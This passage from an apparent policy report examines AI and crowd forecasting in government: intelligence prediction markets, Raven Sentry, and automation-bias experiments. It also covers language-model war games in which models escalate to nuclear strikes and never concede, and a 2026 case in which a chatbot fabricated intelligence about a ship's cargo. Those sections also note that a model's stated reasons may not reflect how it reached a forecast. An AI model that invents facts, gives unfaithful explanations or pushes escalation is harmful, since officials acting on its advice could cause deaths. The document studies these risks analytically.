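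Forecasters also need to define "if you do nothing". In Imperial's scenario the public didn't change its behaviour either, but frightened people would have stayed at home without an order. Comparing the scenario's 510,000 deaths with the deaths under a lockdown therefore counts some voluntary caution as an effect of government policy. Ferguson's colleague Steven Riley did model such caution in March 2020. In his model it stretched the epidemic to as long as 18 months. There were 400,000 to 1.7 million deaths, partly because he assumed that the virus would be several times deadlier when hospitals were overwhelmed. Ferguson thought past epidemics didn't support such a long extension. Behavioural scientists might have helped to narrow the range, but the co-chair of SAGE's modelling group told the inquiry that its links with the behavioural group were "non-existent initially" (Hallett (2025),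 in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*).

Part of a warning can still be tested quickly. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that new restrictions take two to three weeks to show up in hospital figures, so a forecast of intensive care cases over the next two weeks can be scored almost regardless of how the government responds. If cases double every three days instead of the six the model predicted, ministers will know within days that its longer scenarios are too slow. Britain had little chance to make this check in time because it began limited testing of intensive care patients only in early March.

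## Accurate forecasts that intelligence agencies did not use

In 2010 the American intelligence agencies set up an internal prediction market where staff could forecast world events. Over the next decade, about 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts there. The market closed in 2020, and an official who knew it well estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited it only 10 to 20 times.

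### A market on the secret network

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market ran on a classified network and used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. A contract might pay one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If it traded at 0.60, the traders as a group thought the chance was about 60%. An analyst who thought the chance was 80% could buy at 0.60 and expect to gain 0.20 on each contract. Her purchases would push the price up towards her estimate.

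The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) helped launch this market while sponsoring the public tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Most of the project's volunteers entered their probabilities directly, and software combined them. This method, which researchers call a prediction poll, is easier to use than a market because nobody has to learn to trade.

### Better than the reports?

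*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with the agencies' ordinary work. It used 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports, each of which reflected a consensus among analysts from several agencies. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and wrote down the probability that each passage seemed to imply. The market's probabilities missed the outcome by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 42 for the reports. The traders' newer information explains little of this gap, since the reports' average miss fell only to 39 points when the readers adjusted their interpretations for recent events.

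The readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. Eighty-three questions had answers from at least two readers, and on 22 of these the readers' interpretations differed by 50 points or more.

In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, Mandel (2019), a researcher at Canada's defence department, objected that the study's results reflected the readers' own opinions as much as the content of the reports. Each reader gave a personal forecast before interpreting the report, and the two numbers tended to be positively correlated. Mandel also scored the personal forecasts, which the original paper had not compared with the market.

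| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |

Five analysts working alone did as well as the market. They were ahead of the market after reading the reports, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087). Mandel concludes that the study neither confirms nor rules out a benefit from the market.

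Experienced colleagues' interpretations of the reports' forecasts scored no better than always answering 50%. Either the forecasts were poor or the colleagues couldn't tell what they were, and a president reading the reports would have been badly served either way. The market's forecasts were also imperfect. All six events with a market probability above 80% happened, but only four of the 15 with a probability between 60% and 80% did.

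The reports were still worth reading for their analysis. In 37 cases, a reader's forecast moved away from a report's apparent conclusion after they read it, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate. Stastny and Lehner suggest using crowds to estimate what will happen and written analysis to explain why.

### Where "30% better" comes from

The best-known claim about this period is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had secret information by about 30%. David Ignatius reported it in a Washington Post column on 1 November 2013, citing an unnamed participant in the project and comparing the top forecasters with the average analyst who could read intercepts. The Washington Times repeated the figure in spring 2014, crediting it to NPR. Tetlock has put the margin over the classified market at "25 or 30 percent". He seems to mean a Brier score that much lower, according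 to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If the analysts scored 0.20, a score 30% lower would be 0.14.

The main evidence is a study led by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager. It used 139 questions that both the Good Judgment Project and the classified market answered between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The project's best method scored 34.7% better than the market. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had been scored when Ignatius's column appeared, so he must have relied on other evidence or on a small part of this data. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company Good Judgment, say they don't know what Ignatius saw.

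The winning method was a formula for combining forecasts. It took recent forecasts from a large pool of volunteers, most of them not superforecasters, and gave more weight to people with good records. Then it pushed the result away from 50%. One common way to do this is to raise the odds to a power:

new odds = (p / (1 − p))ᵃ

If the combined forecast p is 70%, the odds are 2.33. With a = 2, they become 5.44, a probability of 84%. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, because together they have reason to be more confident than any one of them alone.

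The analysts' market had no such correction. The strongest criticism of the 30% claim is that much of the gap came from this difference in method (*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, 2022, by the users technicalities and Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb). When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The researchers also picked the winning formula after seeing the results, but this matters less because several other formulas came within 2% of it.

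The study also did not include a group made up only of superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge this and add that a superforecaster market the following year was about as accurate as the winning formula. This suggests that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market too, but the inference combines two comparisons from different years that used different questions.

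The study is even weaker evidence about the value of classified information. Analysts chose which questions to answer, and some may have been forecasting casually outside their specialty, such as a Horn of Africa specialist predicting the price of the rouble. Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, admits that its forecasts add little when a political decision depends on classified information, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*.

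The evidence still shows that volunteers without security clearances, whose forecasts were combined with a good formula, beat cleared analysts trading in a thin market. This should have encouraged intelligence agencies, which could have collected probabilities from their own analysts and combined them with a similar formula at little cost. Yet none of the officials in the main study of these programmes knew of any attempt to include prediction poll results in a finished report.

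### Why the market closed

That study, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), draws on interviews with 25 people who had experience producing or using intelligence. The immediate cause of the closure was that no office wanted to run the market. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system fell outside the agency's research mission. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

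The researchers sorted the interviewees' explanations for the market's lack of influence into five groups. Most people gave more than one.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Ignorance or doubt about the forecasts' accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

The first group includes threats to analysts' standing. A market gives a junior analyst's trade the same weight as a senior analyst's, which is awkward for people who have spent 20 years becoming the agency's authority on a country. It also leaves a record, and one interviewee thought mid-level officials would be very apprehensive about a system that showed where they had been inaccurate. Analysts also gained nothing by citing the market, because no manager had asked them to.

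Policymakers had not asked most of the questions. One interviewee called the forecasts "interesting, but not immediately relevant", the kind of material officials intend to read but rarely do. Another said that most big foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. Under the cost-loss rule, this is true unless the government's threshold for acting lies between those two probabilities. Someone has to work out that threshold first, and the market's staff were not in the policy meetings where they could have helped do so.

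A few interviewees wanted reasons along with the probability. One said that consumers of intelligence struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it, which neither the market nor the tournament collected systematically. The researchers had expected this to be a larger problem, but they classed answers from only two of the 25 interviewees as complaints about transparency. Some of the lack of interest may still have had the same cause.

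Interviewees largely agreed that the remedy was a senior official who would ask to see the crowd's forecasts and budget for them. One thought that printing some of the forecasts in the President's Daily Brief would have been enough to make other offices want to use them. Sixty per cent of interviewees also favoured requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement, but opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

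These percentages are rough. The key question was how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage, which prompts people to talk about sponsors and budgets. The researchers also found many of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so analysts who had never cared about the market are probably underrepresented. One such analyst they interviewed said he had assumed its users were "people who were bored" and had no actual job.

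A companion paper, *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), reports that most of the officials interviewed preferred percentages to words. This fits poorly with the idea that officials aren't interested in numbers, and it suggests the same bias, since people who agree to an interview about forecasting may like numbers more than their bosses do.

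### A market that never opened and one that stayed open

The agencies had good reason to keep their market quiet and run it without real money. In 2001 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began funding work on prediction markets, which led to the Policy Analysis Market. Traders would have bought and sold contracts on the economic, civil and military future of eight countries, including Egypt, Iran and Iraq. The Pentagon hoped to enrol 10,000 traders by October 2003 and expected to spend $8 million on setting up the market, according to the magazine Reason.

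On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference about the Pentagon's planned terrorism futures market. Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" (quoted in *A Case for Terror Futures?*, 2003). The next morning, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee announced that the Pentagon had agreed to drop the plan (Mark, 2003, *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*). The economist Robin Hanson, who had promoted the idea, answered that intelligence work already involves paying unsavoury people and that a market was less morally compromised. The market had made no forecasts, so nobody learned whether it would have been accurate. Its opponents objected to profiting from deaths, so accurate forecasts would not have changed their minds.

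Britain's version has lasted longer. Cosmic Bazaar opened in April 2020 as a prediction poll for civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes questions such as whether China will invade Taiwan by a given date and how far Arctic sea ice will shrink. Within a year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. The site ranks forecasters by accuracy but gives no prizes. It belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office responsible for improving British analysis. The American market had no such owner. By February 2023, Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 forecasters and was comparing its answers on science and technology with those of an American platform, according to INFER (2023), which ran that platform.

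Ciocca and colleagues present Britain's Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States, largely because so many people use it. The American market was also a success by that measure, averaging about 19,000 forecasts a year, while Cosmic Bazaar collected 19,000 in its first 19 months, to November 2021. Participation shows that officials enjoy forecasting, but how often the forecasts appeared in ministers' briefings is a better test. Britain has not published a figure comparable to the American 10 to 20.

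The United States tried again with INFER, which opened a public site in February 2022 and planned two more sites inside the government. The officials interviewed for the *Roadmap* gave, on average, a 74% probability that the government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. INFER has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In December 2024, the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* was still urging the Director of National Intelligence to adopt crowd forecasting.

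### A warning system that soldiers used

Raven Sentry was a machine-learning system that warned of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres in Afghanistan. Thomas Spahr, an American army intelligence officer, described it in a 2024 article. The coalition's intelligence staff in Kabul developed it in 2019 and 2020, when troops were leaving and fewer people would be left to watch for attacks. They trained it on records of past attacks to find similar conditions in unclassified data, including the weather, the calendar, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images.

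By October 2020, attacks followed about 70% of the system's strongest warnings. Spahr considered the system about as accurate as human analysts and much faster. The 70% figure doesn't show how many attacks came without a warning. If the system issued 20 strong warnings and 14 were right, it would score 70% whether there were 15 attacks that season or 150. The figure may also understate the system's skill, because some warnings may have prevented the attacks they predicted.

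The staff trained analysts to question the warnings. When an alert came in, analysts directed other sources, such as a drone, at the location and then judged for themselves. This guarded against automation bias and meant that the analysts' work still mattered. The system ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021, so no one found out whether it would have stayed in use after the people who built it left.

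Raven Sentry was used and the prediction market was not, mainly because a command wanted Raven Sentry, its users already asked the question it answered every day, and it was obvious what to do with the answer. Accuracy explains little of the difference. Few questions that reach a president are like this. "Where should we send the drone tonight?" comes up hundreds of times and gets an answer within days, whereas a forecast about a coup may arrive once and leave everyone unsure how to respond.

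### Do people distrust algorithms?

Officials may be reluctant to use forecasts simply because of algorithm aversion, but experiments on it have had mixed results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who coined the term, had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants first saw the results of a statistical model's forecasts, a human's forecasts, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model or on a human forecaster, often themselves. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it make smaller errors than the human.

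Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 30%, hears an estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5 by moving halfway toward it. People gave the same number more weight when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people.

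The two results are compatible because the participants faced different situations. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail and could take some of its advice without giving up their own view, while Dietvorst's had seen it fail and had to choose one forecaster or the other. An AI adviser will start in the first situation and move towards the second, because even a good forecaster is visibly wrong many times.

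Logg and colleagues also found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This agrees with the interviews, in which experts' confidence in their own judgement was a bigger obstacle than distrust of machines. Distrust of machines is also an unlikely reason for ignoring the prediction market, since its forecasts came from the analysts' own colleagues.

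### What cheap AI forecasts would change

An AI forecaster can give reasons for its forecasts. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly complained that forecasts lacked reasons, but providing them may help more officials than that, because those who found bare probabilities useless might have used them with an argument attached. However, the written reasons may not be what actually produced the forecast, and a fluent explanation can lead officials to trust a forecast more than they should.

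Speed and low cost are probably more important. Before a market can answer a policymaker's question, somebody must word it precisely, post it, and wait for enough people to trade. An AI system can answer within minutes, so an official could ask about the exact meeting or border crossing that worries her, then ask again with one condition changed. This would do much to solve the problem of questions nobody had asked. She would still have to decide how high a probability must be before she acts, though a good system could prompt her to think about it.

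Analysts have more to fear from an AI forecaster than they had from a prediction market. The market drew on their knowledge and let the best of them show their skill. An AI that answers every question makes it easy to compare each analyst's forecasts with its own. If managers use that comparison to rank staff, analysts will have good reason to dismiss the AI after its first conspicuous mistake. Raven Sentry suggests giving analysts the job of challenging the AI's warnings instead.

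Even an inexpensive forecasting system needs an agency willing to run it. IARPA and the National Intelligence Council had a working product, but it lapsed because neither wanted to run it. An AI forecaster that reads secret files would need an office to secure it, check its record and defend its budget. A minister or agency head could create most of the demand for its forecasts with one standing instruction that the daily briefing show the AI's probability beside the analysts', that the analysts explain any gap of more than, say, 15 points, and that both be scored when the answer is known.

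## Language models in simulated and real crises

In a crisis a leader may have only hours to decide, so quick advice from an AI is especially attractive and there is little time to check it. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how readily they escalate, and measured how often people follow a machine's bad advice. The 2026 American war with Iran added real cases.

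### Early war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations, all run by the same language model. Each turn, the model chose every nation's actions, which ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and a second model described the consequences. All five models they tested escalated, often unpredictably, with frequent arms races and rare nuclear strikes. The models did little to de-escalate, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. Companies replaced those models long ago, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

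### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models, though their makers have since released stronger ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

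On each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, then forecasts the opponent's next move. It then announces an intended action and privately chooses its actual one, which may be different. Both sides move at the same time. The 30 options run from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scores them on a scale that ends at 1,000, but the models receive only verbal descriptions. Occasionally the program replaces a model's choice with a more extreme one and tells only that model that it was an accident.

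| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. The percentages count both sides of those games, so each is a share of 14 performances. Gemini's 7% therefore represents one performance.

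At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The opponent backed down after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when it was losing badly. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, in 6.9% of moves.

Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, though GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one case, GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and the program turned them into a full exchange. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Advice to make a move just short of catastrophe therefore depends on everyone carrying out the order exactly, which a real army might not do.

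GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate much further when a game had a deadline. The median of its highest escalation in each game was 900 with a deadline, compared with 175, the level of nuclear posturing, without one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight performances with a deadline and in one of the six without. If those nine cases had fallen at random among its 14 performances, they would have included all eight with a deadline only about 0.3% of the time.

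Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the deadline may not be the cause either. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, including one about the survival of the regime and one about fear of a first strike, and those scenarios might lead a model to escalate more even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges this but still thinks the deadline is the likelier cause, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would show which explanation is right.

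The models' forecasts of their opponents are probably the part of the experiment closest to an adviser's work. Claude's forecasts were good in the open-ended games, missing by an average of 85 points on the scale. But on turn 11 of a 12-turn game, when Claude was close to total victory, it took an earlier threat that GPT-5.2 had not carried out as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down, just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. The COVID-19 ensemble had a similar weakness at turning points.

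### Names, phrases and roles

A model's advice can depend on small differences in wording. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios written by experts. Its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than the others. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

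That may just reflect the models' training data. Historians and journalists have written a great deal about American and British interventions, and a model that has learned what each country usually does may recommend the same thing when asked what the country should do. A British minister would then get advice that leans towards force partly because the question mentions Britain. Her staff could easily check for this by asking the same question with the countries' names changed.

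In Payne's games, too, both roles may have encouraged models to escalate. Some prompts for the leader of the rising power included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude quoted when explaining why it had to press its advantage. Models playing the declining power reasoned that they had to avoid looking weak.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had language models simulate teams facing the same crisis. The experts and the models agreed considerably on the general approach but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. The personalities assigned to the simulated players mattered less than one might expect. Payne later summarised the study as showing that models were much more aggressive than the experts, which is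 stronger than Lamparth and colleagues' own summary.

Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to how their teams behaved. This is a problem for Forethought's proposed scenario tool, in which a language model would play each actor. If the model plays a cautious foreign minister and a reckless one the same way, the tool's results will suggest that it hardly matters who is in office, and a minister reading the summary won't know that this is an artefact of the model.

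### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne's models played heads of state rather than advising them. Each had a country, a leader's character and an opponent to beat, and every game ended with a winner, so a model that pressed on was doing roughly what the rules rewarded. The 95% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the same models would advise a president to use nuclear weapons. Payne also stresses that the scenarios are artificial and that nobody proposes to let language models make such decisions.

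Some of the behaviour could still carry over when a model advises rather than plays. An adviser also has to forecast the rival's next move, and a model that predicts a quiet opponent will stay quiet will do so in either role. The lack of concessions is also a concern. President Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. An adviser that never suggests concessions might have omitted that option, and a president under time pressure might not have noticed.

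The benchmark of foreign-policy decisions is closer to advice because models must recommend an action, but each scenario is a single choice with no opponent to respond. In the Freeciv experiment by Li and colleagues, models advised another player over a whole game, though not in a realistic crisis. A more direct test would give one model the same crisis in three forms, asking it to play the leader, to recommend a move, and to list the options with the probable result of each. If the model raised concessions only when listing options, governments would know to ask for the list.

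Rivera and colleagues raised a different worry, that busy leaders might carry out an adviser's proposals with so little thought that the adviser would in effect be in charge. Whether that happens depends on the leaders.

### Who follows a machine's mistakes

In 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Each person saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After answering, the person usually received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The suggestion was right or wrong at random, and the person could then change their answer.

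People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. A minister who has used a chatbot for a few months may therefore be more at risk of over-relying on AI than one who has never used one. The result for the most knowledgeable group is less certain because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the group consists largely of people who had used or heard about AI more than others had.

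Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed their answers just over half as often. They were also influenced by how reliable the adviser was said to be, switching 8.5% of the time when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The comparison group switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%.

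Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and experience with AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice round, which had no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would produce. People who can't do a task have good reason to take any advice on offer and little ability to notice when it is wrong. If this explanation is right, knowledge of the subject is what protects an official from a bad adviser, and training in AI would be a poor substitute.

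Better advisers may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But the more accurate aid can still be the better choice. Suppose one aid is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and its users, who don't trust it, catch 15 of the mistakes, so five get through. If another aid is wrong in two cases out of 100, only two mistakes get through even if its users have stopped checking and catch neither.

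Overruling a machine can be just as deadly as trusting one. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. American forces planned with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

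Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to strike it, as the Pentagon's chief AI officer said at a Palantir conference (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that links to a Reuters report.

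Humans made the original mistake. American databases listed the compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but by 2017 a wall apparently separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

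The officials, who had taken part in an internal Pentagon review, told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates and that Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Missing such a problem because Maven did not flag it would be a clear omission error.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and the feature has reportedly caught some. This addition shows that such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir had promised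 one.

Others play down the role of AI. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers who say the compound was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a comparison of old and new images could have revealed the school. These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's, since people created the false record and trust in Maven may have been one reason nobody caught it.

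The speed of the campaign also mattered. If one in 500 entries on a target list is wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets will probably hit no wrong ones, but a force that strikes 1,000 should expect to hit two. Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for extra confirmation. US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. If that person had tried to check 1,000 targets in the 48 hours before the attack, without sleeping, they would have had less than three minutes for each. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams looked at the site before the missiles were launched.

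### What is known about Maven and Claude

It is well established that an American missile hit the school and that the targeting records were out of date. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven is weaker, because it comes from unnamed officials describing a report the Pentagon has not released. Military officials have a reason to blame the software, and Palantir has a reason to blame the data. Outsiders cannot tell whether Maven's AI judged the compound to be a good target or passed on the label people had given it.

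The school might have been struck even without Maven, because the compound was already in the databases and planners working by hand could have relied on the same record. But they could not have prepared so many targets so quickly, so they might have reached the compound later or examined it for longer.

Less is known about Claude, Anthropic's model. Until shortly before the war, it was the only AI model authorised for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon had six months to phase them out. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the attack on Iran began within hours of that order and used Anthropic's tools. Albergotti writes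 that Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. No public evidence shows that Claude summarised the file on Minab, or chose or ranked any target there.

There is little broader evidence on Maven's accuracy. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that it identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts (Air Force Times). Those figures are old, and they measure object recognition, whereas the error at Minab was a wrong label on a building in plain sight. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied early use of Maven in Somalia and found that harm to civilians rose after its introduction. This undermines the claim that AI targeting had made strikes safer, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, since commanders may have changed how often they struck and whom they targeted over the same period.

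### A shipment that did not exist

A language model's role is much clearer in another episode from the same war. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning an operation (Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). A chatbot had made up the claim about the cargo. Officials found the error shortly before American forces were due to intercept the ship (Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*).

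*“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a blog post based on the CNN story, adds that the analyst used AI twice, first to interpret information about the cargo and then to write up the answer as a standard intelligence report. If so, the second step may have done as much harm as the first, because officers would question a chatbot's guess but expect a report in the official format to have gone through human checks. The KGB's London cables similarly made newspaper stories look like secret intelligence.

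At Minab, AI could have helped by comparing each target with recent images and public maps and sending any mismatches to a person. In the ship case, if every claim in a report had to link to its source document, any reader could have looked for the nuclear parts in the original records.

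## Advice when AI progress outruns government procedure

Suppose a government needs nine months to write a rule about AI. If AI is progressing twice as fast as it used to, then by the time the rule takes effect, AI will have made as much progress as it once made in 18 months. If it is progressing ten times as fast, it will have made seven and a half years' worth, as if a ministry had begun drafting in early 2019, when the best language models were barely coherent, and published the rule in the summer of 2026. An AI adviser could shorten the nine months, but much of that time goes on steps that better analysis can't speed up.

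### Where the two figures come from

The figure of 2 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

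The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many AI tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, a nine-month rule-making process spans about a year of progress at the old pace, which a government could probably tolerate, but if it is 2.8 times as fast, the same process spans more than two years.

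The acceleration in AI progress is better established than its cause. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Epoch AI separately found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress, but linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

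The pace could also change while officials are still drafting. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled overall progress. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Suppose extra computing power and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. For the total to double from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the contribution from better methods without more computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much research work.

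Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times, or perhaps ten once the easiest discoveries have been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12, though people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them. If better models multiply researchers' work further, k will rise. If k rose steadily from 2 to 4 over nine months, the rule would span 27 months of progress at the old pace instead of 18.

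*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. An intelligence explosion, also called a takeoff, is a period of rapid AI progress driven largely by AI systems doing AI research. The argument starts with research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before.

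While AI does little of the world's research, this hardly affects the total. Once AI and people contribute equally, it changes everything. If each contributes one unit, the total a year later is

1 × 1.04 + 1 × 25 ≈ 26

which is 13 times the original two units. Human research effort growing at 4% would take about 65 years to increase that much.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort because discoveries get harder and many experiments can't be rushed. Forethought expects mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development. Its projection also depends on current trends lasting until AI does as much research as people do. A leader should therefore treat k = 10 as a case to prepare for and k = 2 as a rough description of one company in 2026. METR's figure covers AI models' scores on tasks with clear answers, while Forethought's covers technology in general. At k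 = 2, a rule about what models can do would go out of date faster than a rule about how hospitals use them.

### One rule at both speeds

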